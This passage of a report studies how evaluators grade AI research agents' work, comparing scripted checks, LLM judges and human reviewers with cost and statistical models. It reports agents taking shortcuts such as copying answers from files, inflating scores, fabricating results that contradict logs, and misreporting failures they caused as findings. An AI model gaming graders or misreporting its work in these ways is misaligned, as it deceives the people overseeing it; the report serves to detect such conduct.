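Each agent could also get reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, none of these reviews recommended acceptance. They included many of the human reviewers' main objections. One was that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that the tabular model's internals offered no advantage, which is essentially Nguyen's criticism. Others were that the personality traits were hand-picked and that it was unclear how a fixed word list could distinguish a wordy answer from a change of topic.

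These results favour AI review, but other tools were less strict. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents cited the recommendation in their final reports. The subagent was also milder than the experts, usually giving a "weak reject". It mentioned the most serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the experiments needed to change.

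The study can't show how well the subagent distinguishes good papers from bad ones, because both papers deserved rejection. Evaluators could measure its false-alarm rate by giving it the original human papers, preferably before publication and with the authors' names removed.

### What maintainers find after the tests pass

Software projects also show what people notice after an automatic check. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original authors' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then examined 15 patches (proposed code changes), four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready for maintainers to merge.

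| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were a fairly good guide to whether the core function worked, although one patch with a faulty core passed. They gave little indication of the other problems, which were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge. These were rough judgements by people who did not maintain the projects.

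In March 2026 METR reported a larger study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches to their own projects. Of these patches, 265 had passed automatic tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

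METR divided the maintainers' merge rates by the 68% figure to adjust for their inconsistency, so if they would merge 34% of a model's patches, METR reports 50%. After this adjustment, the models' success rates were still 24 points lower on average than their test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The adjustment is correct only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose that they accept a share f of bad patches and 68% of good ones. If g is the true share of good patches, the share they accept is 0.68g + f(1 − g), so an observed rate of 34% implies

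g = (0.34 − f) / (0.68 − f)

This is 50% if f is zero and 41% if f is 10%, so the adjustment may overstate the models' performance. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted figure in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because they were poorly styled or didn't follow the project's standards. Style matters less in research, since untidy code can produce a valid result. The agents also had just one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

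Both studies compare people with automatic tests. Neither tested an LLM judge, which might have raised many of the same objections after reading the code. In research grading, the closest equivalent to the tests is a script that rescores a checkpoint. The maintainers' results are a reason not to treat a passing score from such a script as a full review.

### Restoring credit that a script denied

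Human review can also raise a score. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of its developers, reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that manual checks had raised an agent's score from 78% to 95%. Nicholas Carlini, who submitted the agent, had noticed that the automatic grader was rejecting correct answers.

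The developers had run each paper's code three times and used the results to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula gives

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about m ± 5s

The interval allows for ordinary variation between runs. But if the code gives the same result each time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. In those cases, the grader rejected answers that were off only by a tiny rounding error. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader rejected reasonable interpretations that the developers hadn't anticipated.

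The developers found these problems in eight tasks, checked the agent's answers by hand and marked them all correct. They removed another task because its code needed a dataset that was no longer online. Few of these errors were apparent when they built the benchmark, because the best agents at the time scored only about 20% and rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

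An evaluator who rechecks only the failures can only raise the score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later used language models to search the agents' logs for suspicious passes as well as unfair failures, then inspected every failed or flagged task by hand. They found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 in which an agent could take a shortcut, for example by copying the answer from a file already in the project folder. The 95% may therefore have included some undeserved passes.

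Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed these tasks and added new ones. The best agent then scored 100%, so shortcuts don't explain the high scores. They warn that the search wasn't exhaustive, because a reviewer has to specify what to look for and some problems appear only in particular runs. Human reviewers could still have missed a wrongly passed task that the models didn't flag.

### How much human reviewers disagree

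The best evidence on how consistently expert reviewers judge papers comes from NeurIPS, which sent a sample of submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the 2021 committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with 43 of 166 (25.9%) in 2014.

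The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%. Cohen's kappa is therefore

κ = 1 − 23.0 / 35.1 = 0.34

One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that a simulation of peer-review noise that does not need duplicate committees produces nearly the same disagreement rate for 2021.

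When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers why the two committees had disagreed about a paper, 48% of the responses said that the paper was borderline. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected for a fatal flaw. With only one committee, whether such a paper was accepted would have depended on chance.

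The committees agreed even less on which papers needed an ethics review. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they had only three in common. If all the flags were justified and the committees worked independently, each caught only about 13% of the papers that needed a review. The true share may be higher, since reviewers were unsure what to flag and some flags were probably unnecessary.

Reviewers of AI submissions should agree more often on questions they can answer from the files, as the annotators who traced numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues did. But much of the disagreement at NeurIPS was about how serious a problem was or how much a contribution was worth, which the code and checkpoints won't settle.

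### Other limits of human review

Reviewers may judge work differently if they know that an AI produced it. METR concealed this from the maintainers, but the reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew, and they had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but noted that this didn't belong in a formal review. An agent that found a good but different approach could easily suffer from being compared with the reviewers' own work. But many of the criticisms don't depend on the reviewers' preferences, and Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews so other experts could check them.

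Suitable experts are also scarce. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed a specialist in that exact question who was willing to spend days on the review. METR's four maintainers covered only three of the 12 projects in its benchmark. The people best qualified to recognise a copied method have often worked on competing methods, so an evaluator may have to choose between an expert reviewer and an independent one.

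A person who reviews many similar submissions is also likely to get tired. An evaluator can randomize the order so that no agent is always reviewed last, which makes the comparison fairer, but tired reviewers will still miss defects.

Length may be the most serious limit on code review for research submissions. The human patches in METR's 2026 study changed about 17 lines on average, which a maintainer can read in full. Kirgis and colleagues describe their agents' code as a sprawling set of folders, produced over hundreds of experiments. A diff helps less here because the agents wrote most of the code from scratch, so nearly every line counts as a change.

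Reading a random sample of files works poorly when a defect depends on several parts of the code. If recognising a breach requires seeing two particular files, a reviewer who reads a random half of the files has only about a 25% chance of seeing both. Reviewers usually do better to start from the reported score and work backwards through the scoring script, the checkpoint and the training code to the data. This covers the files that produced the result but not the runs the agent discarded.

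## How evaluators divide the work between checks, judges and people

An expert can spend days tracing a reported score back through an agent's code, so evaluators leave part of the work to scripts and LLM judges. They divide the work in four main ways, which they can combine.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who decides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts run before any judge | The write-up, code and logs | The scripts can block a submission; a judge or a person decides the rest | Defects that nobody wrote a rule for |
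| A judge sorts and escalates | Every submission | The judge when it is confident, otherwise a person | Confident mistakes |
| People review every top result | The highest-scoring submissions | People at the top, scripts or judges below | Errors lower down, including good work that the grader failed |
| A judge gathers evidence | The submission and the judge's list of suspected defects | A person | Defects missing from the list |

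### Scripts before any judge

A script costs almost nothing to run, so an evaluator can run it on everything and pay for a judge only when a submission gets through. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, describe a system of this kind, released in November. It takes a workspace, meaning a folder with an agent's code, logs and report, and either approves it or blocks it and lists the lines at fault. Its scripts examine the following:

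- **Claims.** The agent registers each claim in a ledger, and the claim counts as supported only after passing seven gates. One gate confirms that the log exists and that the run finished. Others look for the planned random seeds, baselines and ablations, for selection on test data, and for changes to the claim's wording after the latest evidence.
- **Numbers.** A tracer looks up the report's decimals in the logs, allowing for rounding and percentages. It flags a number that has no source, has the wrong sign, or is missing from the log that the report cites for it.
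- **Code.** Another script reads the code without running it and searches for six patterns. Examples are a score typed directly into a print statement, invented data that the program uses when the real data is missing, and a model chosen by its test score.

Four of the seven gates rely largely on what the agent declares about its own runs, so a false declaration could get through. The number tracer is less vulnerable to this because it reads the logs. Yang and colleagues cite an audit of 144 AI-written papers in which 85.9% of the fabricated results contradicted the existing logs.

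Yang and colleagues tested the scripts on 16 workspaces, seven of them defective. The scripts blocked five of the seven (71.4%) before any paid review. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 92%. The researchers already knew these workspaces when they finalised the rules, so the result may overstate how well the scripts work. They had also planted five of the seven defects themselves.

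One of the five blocks was partly accidental. An agent had reported a sales total of 720.591 when the monthly figures added up to 720.587. The scripts blocked the report, but they still blocked it after the researchers corrected the total, because the tracer couldn't match 28 other figures that the agent had converted to millions of dollars. The scripts therefore detected only four of the seven defects.

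They missed a program that divided the errors within each segment of the data by the size of the whole sample. The tracer can't catch this kind of mistake because the same wrong number appears in both the report and the log. They also missed a conclusion that went beyond the results.

The scripts wrongly blocked two of the nine sound workspaces. In one, the agent had correctly calculated a confidence interval from 25 errors in 10,000 test cases and explained how, but hadn't saved the interval to a log. In the other, the report described a result as 1.4598 points "below" another, while the log recorded −1.4598. The researchers had originally labelled the first workspace defective and changed the label after an internal audit.

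OpenAI's Codex, which read the same workspaces as an LLM judge, caught all seven defects and passed all nine sound workspaces. In this test, then, the scripts added nothing to the judge's recall. Their advantage was that they left Codex only nine of the 16 workspaces to review, at the price of two wrong blocks. This trade gets worse as defects become rarer. If only 10% of submissions were defective and the scripts performed as they did here, they would block

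0.1 × 5/7 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 27%

of all submissions, and about three-quarters of those would be sound.

A second test used 21 scenarios that the researchers had not seen while writing the rules, each with a temptation to cut corners. The agent finished 18 of them and resisted the temptation every time, so the test could measure false alarms but not recall. The code checks raised none. The number tracer wrongly flagged two of 289 numbers, a rate of 0.7%, but the two were in different reports, so it would have blocked 11% of the reports. Longer papers would do worse. If each number independently had the same chance of a false flag, a paper with 200 of them would have a

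1 − (287/289)²⁰⁰ = 75%

chance of at least one. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend blocking a submission outright for a forbidden code pattern, but passing the number flags to the LLM judge as evidence.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) says that a deterministic check "catches exactly what it was written to catch". CrossAudit, the system it studies, runs scripted checks and then an LLM auditor that grades each finding as a blocker or as advice. CrossAudit won't run if the evaluator lists the same company as the maker of both the research agent's model and the auditor's. This is a sensible precaution against shared blind spots, but in an experiment by Song (2026), cited in *VeriLoop*, review by a second model did not consistently beat review by the same model. Using both kinds of review raised recall from 42.7% to 56.7%.

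### ScientistTwo's integrity audits

Developers also use such checks to support claims about their own research agents. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) present a Google Cloud system that takes a problem from a published paper and tries to improve on the human result. They report that it succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, with an average relative gain of 25.2%.

ScientistTwo went through four audits like those in *ScientistOne*: a rerun of the code, a search for violations of the task's specification, a check of the references, and a check of the written method. Nam and colleagues, who built the system, report that it passed all four and that none of its 1,814 references was invented. These results carry less weight than they would if they came from an outside evaluator.

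Google Research's *Science One Framework*, an account of the earlier system, describes the score check as a completely independent rerun. In *ScientistOne*, the search for violations flagged a paper by another research agent, whose program had inflated its score by moving values between the columns of a table. The score measured how often a computer could reuse stored results, and a rerun would have reproduced the inflated value.

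A paper could also pass all four audits with a gain that came partly from luck. ScientistTwo revises an idea until it beats the published result on the full benchmark or runs out of attempts, then selects its best idea. If the final score comes from the same benchmark, it will tend to be too high because choosing the best result favors lucky scores, as it does when choosing the best of many training runs.

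### Letting a judge decide the cases it is sure of

A judge can take over more of the work if it knows when it is likely to be wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a procedure for deciding when to accept a judge's verdict. They developed it for a simpler task, choosing the better of two texts, but the same steps could apply to passing or failing a submission:

1. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each case in a set that people have already labelled.
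2. The evaluator chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable chance that the procedure will miss this target.
3. Starting from a very strict confidence threshold, the evaluator counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases at or above it, and calculates an upper limit for the true rate.
4. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last value before the upper limit exceeds α.
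5. On new cases, the judge decides only when its confidence reaches the threshold. The rest go to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold.

If λ is the chosen threshold, the guarantee is that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose that α and δ are both 10%. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge is confident about 100 labelled cases and disagrees with people on four. The upper limit is 7.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. At 0.8, the judge is confident about 200 cases and disagrees on 16. The observed disagreement rate is 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the evaluator stays at 0.9. Using the observed rate instead would make the threshold depend too much on which cases happened to be in the labelled set.

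The confidence score comes from simulating several people. Jung and colleagues show the judge a few examples of one person's choices and prompt it to judge the new case, then repeat this with examples from others. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low. With GPT-4 as the judge, this halved the average gap between confidence and actual agreement, compared with using the probability the judge assigned to its answer or prompting it to rate its own confidence.

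In a test on chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences 78% of the time when it judged every pair. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement and used two cheaper models before GPT-4. The three models together decided 63% of cases, and GPT-4 made 17.5% of those decisions. The decisions met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as expected when the allowed risk of missing it (δ) is 10%. No model's confidence was high enough to decide the remaining 37%, which a research evaluator would have to send to people.

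The cases passed to people would be the harder ones. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each case and found that, on average, 90% of people agreed with the majority on cases the models had decided, but only 82% did on cases the models had declined. One human reviewer may therefore not be enough for an escalated submission.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Badly calibrated confidence scores do the most damage when an evaluator takes them at face value. In the chatbot test, letting GPT-4 decide whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target of 85% agreement in only 0.1% of the splits. Setting the threshold on human labels corrects for this, because it doesn't assume that a score of 0.85 means 85% agreement. But if the judge gives its wrong verdicts confidence scores as high as its right ones, no threshold can separate them, and the judge ends up deciding almost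 no cases. An evaluator of research could easily run into this problem, since the confidence scores in the CRED tests weren't good enough to replace human review.

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the judge will see later. A new kind of defect breaks this assumption. If an agent finds a breach that appears in no labelled submission, the judge may be confident because the submission looks like ordinary work, and the labelled data would have given no reason to raise the threshold.

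Jung and colleagues tested a change of this sort by setting the threshold on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. The procedure still met its target more than 90% of the time. However, switching to another chatbot's answers to similar questions is a milder change than having an agent start to disguise test questions as synthetic data.

When defects are rare, a judge that confidently passes everything will agree with people on nearly every submission, so the guarantee can hold and still be useless. To catch defects, an evaluator has to collect defective submissions and set a separate limit on the share of them that the judge confidently passes. It also helps to have people check a random sample of the confident passes, which nobody would otherwise review.

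Agreement among several judges is another possible sign of confidence, but a weaker one than it appears. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine judges that shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44.

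### Parameter Golf and the review of top results

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest that combined automated sorting with human review. Participants had to train the best language model they could in at most ten minutes on eight H100 processors, and the model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes. Over eight weeks, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority mentioned using coding agents.

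The organisers sometimes received hundreds of submissions in a day, too many to inspect by hand without delaying the leaderboard. They built a Codex-based bot to monitor new submissions and flag some for human review. For the main leaderboard, they judged and independently reproduced every entry and confirmed that it had set a record when it arrived.

Reproduction was feasible because the contest's rules limited each training run to 80 minutes of processor time. Each agent in InnovationEval, by contrast, had 3,000 GPU-hours. An evaluator of larger projects might be able to reproduce only a few top results in full.

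Quick review also mattered because when a submission that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other participants' agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. One missed breach could lead to many, so it makes sense to review flagged submissions with high scores first.

Some valid entries came close to breaking the rules. One trained on the test text during evaluation, but it scored each piece before learning from it and started afresh with every document. The organisers accepted the entry after careful review. A script that blocked all training on test text would have rejected it, and so might an LLM judge that missed the order of the steps.

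OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for the bot. The contest is good evidence that the arrangement can handle many submissions, but it doesn't show how many breaches the bot missed in submissions below the leaderboard.

Concentrating human effort on the top results is reasonable because breaches that raise the score collect there. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submissions break the rules, and that each of these is ten times as likely as a valid one to reach the top 20. On average, the number of invalid entries in the top 20 will be

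20 × (10 × 50) / (10 × 50 + 950) ≈ 7

So about a third of the leaderboard would be invalid, compared with 5% of all submissions. People who review the top 20 can remove the seven invalid ones, but about 43 invalid submissions remain below. These hardly matter if the evaluator only wants to know who won, but they matter much more if the evaluator reports each agent's average score or how often agents cheat.

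Reviewing only the passes also misses sound work that the grader wrongly failed. In CORE-Bench, for example, the automatic grader rejected correct answers on eight tasks. An evaluator can partly correct for this by letting submitters appeal or by having people check some of the failures.

### A judge that gathers evidence for a person

An LLM judge can also point out what to check and leave the verdict to a person. The person can confirm in a minute or two that line 40 of a script loads the test set, but could need hours to find that line in a large project.

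Using several judges makes the list more complete. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This suggests that a human reviewer should spend time looking for missing information, where the list is least likely to help. A combined list also includes every system's false alarms, which the test did not measure, so the reviewer may have many to dismiss.

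The greater danger is anchoring, the tendency of a first opinion to pull later judgements towards it. A reviewer who starts with the judge's verdict of "minor problems only" may read the code less sceptically, and one who starts with a list of five suspected defects may check only those five. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites several studies in which people relied too heavily on AI advice, especially when they lacked the time, expertise or incentive to check it. Even reviewers who don't simply accept the advice may see the work differently once a system has ranked or summarised its problems. The studies concern AI-assisted decisions in general, so the size of the effect in research grading is uncertain.

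The potential loss is easy to calculate. Suppose a judge finds 60% of the defects, and a person working alone finds 50%. If they work independently, together they find

1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%

If the person checks only the judge's list, they find at most 60%. The person and the judge would also appear to agree almost perfectly, which an evaluator could mistake for evidence that the judge is reliable.

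A similar problem can arise between two human raters. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), raters checked the numbers in AI-written papers, but on one paper a rater reused the list of numbers that the other had extracted. The developers therefore treat the agreement on that paper as an upper bound.

To limit the judge's influence, the reviewer first examines the submission without seeing the judge's output and records a verdict and a list of defects. The reviewer then reads the judge's findings, checks each one against the files, and notes any change of mind and the reason for it. Keeping the reviewer's first and final verdicts lets the evaluator see how much the judge influenced the result.

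Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. If the person finds a defects, the judge finds b, and c are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / c

If a person finds 10 defects and the judge finds 12, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. The two lists contain 16 different defects, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that all defects are equally easy to find. If the person and the judge tend to miss the same defects, the true total will be higher.

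A full first reading takes as long as an ordinary human review, so evaluators may only be able to do it for some submissions. For the others, they can hide the judge's overall verdict and show only the evidence. This should reduce the verdict's influence, but it won't stop reviewers from concentrating on the listed defects. Hullman recommends showing reviewers examples of rigorous work that automated checks flagged and questionable work that they missed.

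An LLM judge might also be anchored by the agent's own account of its work. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving two Claude models the 16 workspaces with and without a summary from the agent. The summary didn't change either model's majority verdict on any workspace, but 16 cases are too few to rule out an effect.

### How much evaluators should automate

Researchers also disagree about which questions machines should help settle. Hullman, of Northwestern University, distinguishes integrity filtering from epistemic filtering. Integrity filtering checks basic signs that the work is what it claims to be, for example that the references exist and the code reproduces the stated results. Hullman considers current AI well suited to this. Epistemic filtering uses signs that a machine can detect to judge how credible or valuable the research is, and Hullman argues that the usual signs can't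 support such judgments.

Robustness is one of these signs. A machine can repeat an analysis in 100 reasonable ways and count how many give the same result. If 80 agree, that doesn't mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true, because somebody chose the 100 versions and they aren't a random sample.

Replication has a similar weakness. A method that beats its baseline because test data leaked or the baseline was badly tuned can keep beating it in every repetition. A real improvement can also fail to replicate on a benchmark too small to show it reliably. Requiring researchers to register their analysis in advance penalises exploratory work, which is how much of machine learning advances.

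Hullman also shows that an indicator's usefulness depends on the question. In a statistical model fitted to psychology studies, knowing whether a result was statistically significant or had replicated helped determine whether the effect was large compared with the noise, but not whether its reported direction was correct. A single "quality score" would hide this difference.

Hullman argues that leaving the final decision to people doesn't remove the problem, because the flags still influence what reviewers look at and what researchers work on. Hullman doesn't call for a ban, but says developers of review tools should state what each sign is supposed to measure, which decision it should inform and under what assumptions, and how researchers might adapt to it.

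Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, who developed CRED, want a judge to report every false statement in a paper. On this view, machines should verify whatever they can. An evaluator who avoided automated checks of method would leave errors that a machine could have found cheaply and that human reviewers often miss.

The two positions are compatible for much of the work. A false statement about the data source, for example, is an integrity problem for Hullman and an error for CRED. The positions differ when someone has to decide what a verified fact implies. A script can establish that an agent used only one random seed, but whether this invalidates the paper depends on the size of the effect and how general the claim is. It is therefore reasonable to automate the search for such facts and have a person judge how much they matter.

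Hullman's objection has less force when a task has explicit rules. If the rules forbid training on test questions, the evaluator has already decided what a violation means, and a machine that detects one reliably can act on it. But the concern about adaptation probably matters more for AI agents than for human researchers, because a developer can build the filter into the agent. ScientistTwo already does something close to this. It sends each draft to a simulated reviewer and runs more experiments until the review score is good enough. A high score from another AI reviewer is therefore weaker evidence of quality for its papers than for papers written without such a loop.

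## What grading costs and how many human checks are enough

Grading research means paying for the models that act as judges, computing to re-run the agent's code or training, and experts' time. Model fees for a given quality of automated checking have fallen very quickly. Expert time has not become cheaper in the same way, so an evaluator has to decide how many submissions people need to check.

### Model fees, computing and expert time

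Some automated audits cost only cents per task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that looks for errors in benchmarks rather than in submissions. For each task, a model reads the instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software setup, and reports any contradictions between them. Five models audited 50 bioinformatics tasks in under 12 minutes for $14.38. Experts' earlier revisions to 17 of these tasks gave Tu and colleagues 24 known issues to look for.

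| Model | Fee for 50 tasks | Known issues identified exactly (of 24) | Findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | $0.53 | 11 | 114 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.92 | 12 | 102 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.31 | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.64 | 8 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.98 | 13 | 66 |
| All five together | $14.38 | 20 | 383 |

Opus cost 11 times as much as Gemini Flash and identified only two more issues. Using all five models was a better use of money, finding seven more issues than Opus alone for another $8.40. But someone then has to read 383 findings. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to check the 272 that did not match the experts' revisions. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that checking could cost up to seven times as much as the models.

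BenchGuard audits each task in a single request, and a research submission would cost more to audit because it can include logs from hundreds of runs. But extra material isn't always expensive. For 102 tasks in another benchmark, adding an agent's program and its test results raised the fee for all five models from $22.72 to $27.57.

The best evidence on how prices are changing comes from the CRED tests on economics papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that, as of September 2026, the lowest price for 50% recall had fallen about 90-fold in a year, or by half every eight weeks. The lowest price for 20% recall had fallen more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations built largely from open-weight models were especially good value. These figures are for fixed levels of recall, so an evaluator who always buys the most accurate judge may not save as much.

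Dev and colleagues also found that where their best LLM grader matched or beat non-experts, it took less than a thousandth of the time and money. However, the comparison covered essays and long-form answers to biology questions, and a non-expert would be a poor substitute for the specialist needed to grade a research submission.

The cost of computing depends on what the evaluator has to repeat. The table prices four cases at an invented $2.50 per GPU-hour.

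| Work to repeat | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One training run in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest | 1.3 | $3 |
| One seed of a replication in the shadow evaluation on personality | 7 | $18 |
| One test of a new method in the same evaluation | 27 | $68 |
| Eighteen runs to confirm a small gain in InnovationEval | 432 | $1,080 |

Expert time is harder to buy in quantity. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two papers because each review took days of specialist time. Each agent spent roughly $1,000 to $1,200 of its $3,000 budget for model use. If a specialist charged the same hypothetical $100 an hour and took two eight-hour days, the review would cost $1,600, more than the agent spent on model use for the paper. One of the AI reviews the agents obtained was worth $60.

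Epoch AI's staff had a similar experience when they tested models on tasks from their own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that evaluating these tasks took more work than evaluating most standard benchmarks. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. A grader had to understand the experiment well enough to see that the limit had caused them.

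### The cost per submission

An evaluator can compare ways of grading by adding the cost of the checks to the expected harm from what they miss. The cost per submission is

C = j + eh + mL

where j is the fee for the judge and any computing, e is the share of submissions escalated to a person, and h is the cost of a human review. The last term is the share of submissions that are defective and still accepted (m), multiplied by the harm from accepting one (L).

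Suppose people review only the submissions that the judge flags. If d is the share of submissions that are defective, r the judge's recall, f its false-alarm rate and q the human reviewer's recall, then

e = dr + (1 − d)f

m = d(1 − rq)

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose 16% of submissions are defective. The judge costs $5 per submission and has a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. A human review costs $1,000 and catches 90% of defects. If people review only the submissions the judge flags, they review 17% of all submissions, and 4.5% of all submissions are defective but get through.

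Accepting a defective submission to a public leaderboard might cause $2,000 of harm, mostly the work of correcting the ranking later. The harm might be $1 million for a safety decision, such as relying on an agent's finding that a safeguard works.

| Arrangement | Cost per submission, leaderboard | Cost per submission, safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | $320 | $160,000 |
| Judge checks everything, people review its flags | $265 | $44,975 |
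| People review everything, no judge | $1,032 | $17,000 |
| A judge and a person both check everything | $1,011 | $4,205 |

Sending only the flagged submissions to people works best for the leaderboard. For the safety decision, this costs more than ten times as much as having both the judge and a person check everything. The last row assumes that the judge and the person miss defects independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the advantage of using both is smaller.

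With these inputs, having people review everything instead of only the flagged cases is worthwhile once the harm from a bad safety decision exceeds about $29,000, or 29 times the cost of a review. Nobody can estimate that harm precisely, but an evaluator only has to decide whether it is above or below this threshold in a given case.

The judge's fee has little effect on either total. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would save $34 in human review per submission, nearly seven times the fee. A slightly cheaper judge can therefore easily cost more overall if it raises more false alarms.

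The formula leaves out the harm from rejecting sound work. This is reasonable if people check every flagged submission and clear the sound ones. If the judge rejects submissions on its own, it will wrongly reject 4.2% of all submissions in this example, and the evaluator should add that harm to the formula.

### Correcting a judge's count

Evaluators often want to know how common defects are, for example to report how often an agent breaks the rules. The share of submissions that a judge flags is a biased answer, because it includes false alarms and omits missed defects. If θ is the true share of defective submissions and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, the judge flags

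flagged rate = θ × recall + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ, as in the estimate for the 1,000 economics papers, gives

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimates of how common a condition is, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. If a judge flags 17% of submissions and has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is

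(0.17 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%

The judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but only because the true defect rate is close to 20%. If the true rate were 50%, the same judge would flag 42.5% of submissions. The judge's flag rates also understate differences between agents. If 5% of one agent's submissions and 40% of another's are defective, the judge flags 8.75% and 35%, so a 35-point gap appears as a gap of about 26 points.

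The estimate is only as accurate as the recall and specificity used to calculate it. If the judge's recall is actually 0.60, the true rate is 0.12 / 0.55, or about 22%. If its recall is 0.80 but its specificity is actually 0.90, the true rate is only 10%. If its specificity is 0.83, false alarms could account for every flag. An evaluator therefore needs an especially accurate estimate of specificity when defects are uncommon.

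People have to measure recall and specificity by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts. Suppose they check m₁ defective and m₀ sound submissions, and the judge alone grades n others. Writing p for the flagged rate, r for recall and s for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²s(1 − s)/m₀] / (r + s − 1)²

Grading more submissions with the judge reduces only the first term. The other two fall only when people check more cases. A poor judge helps little because the denominator, r + s − 1, is small. If recall and specificity are both 0.55, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

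Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten sound cases and ten defective ones, and using the results to decide how many more of each to check. In the example above, the best division of 200 checks is about 148 sound cases and 52 defective ones. But evaluators don't usually know which submissions are defective before reviewing them. Finding 52 defective ones by random sampling would take about 325 reviews, so this approach works best with planted errors or defects already on record.

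### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many machine verdicts with a few human ones. The evaluator takes the judge's average over a large set of submissions and adds the average difference between people and the judge in a smaller random sample that both have graded:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Hⱼ − Jⱼ)

J is 1 if the judge flags a submission and 0 otherwise, and H records the human verdict in the same way. The first sum covers the N submissions that only the judge has graded, and the second covers the n that people have also checked.

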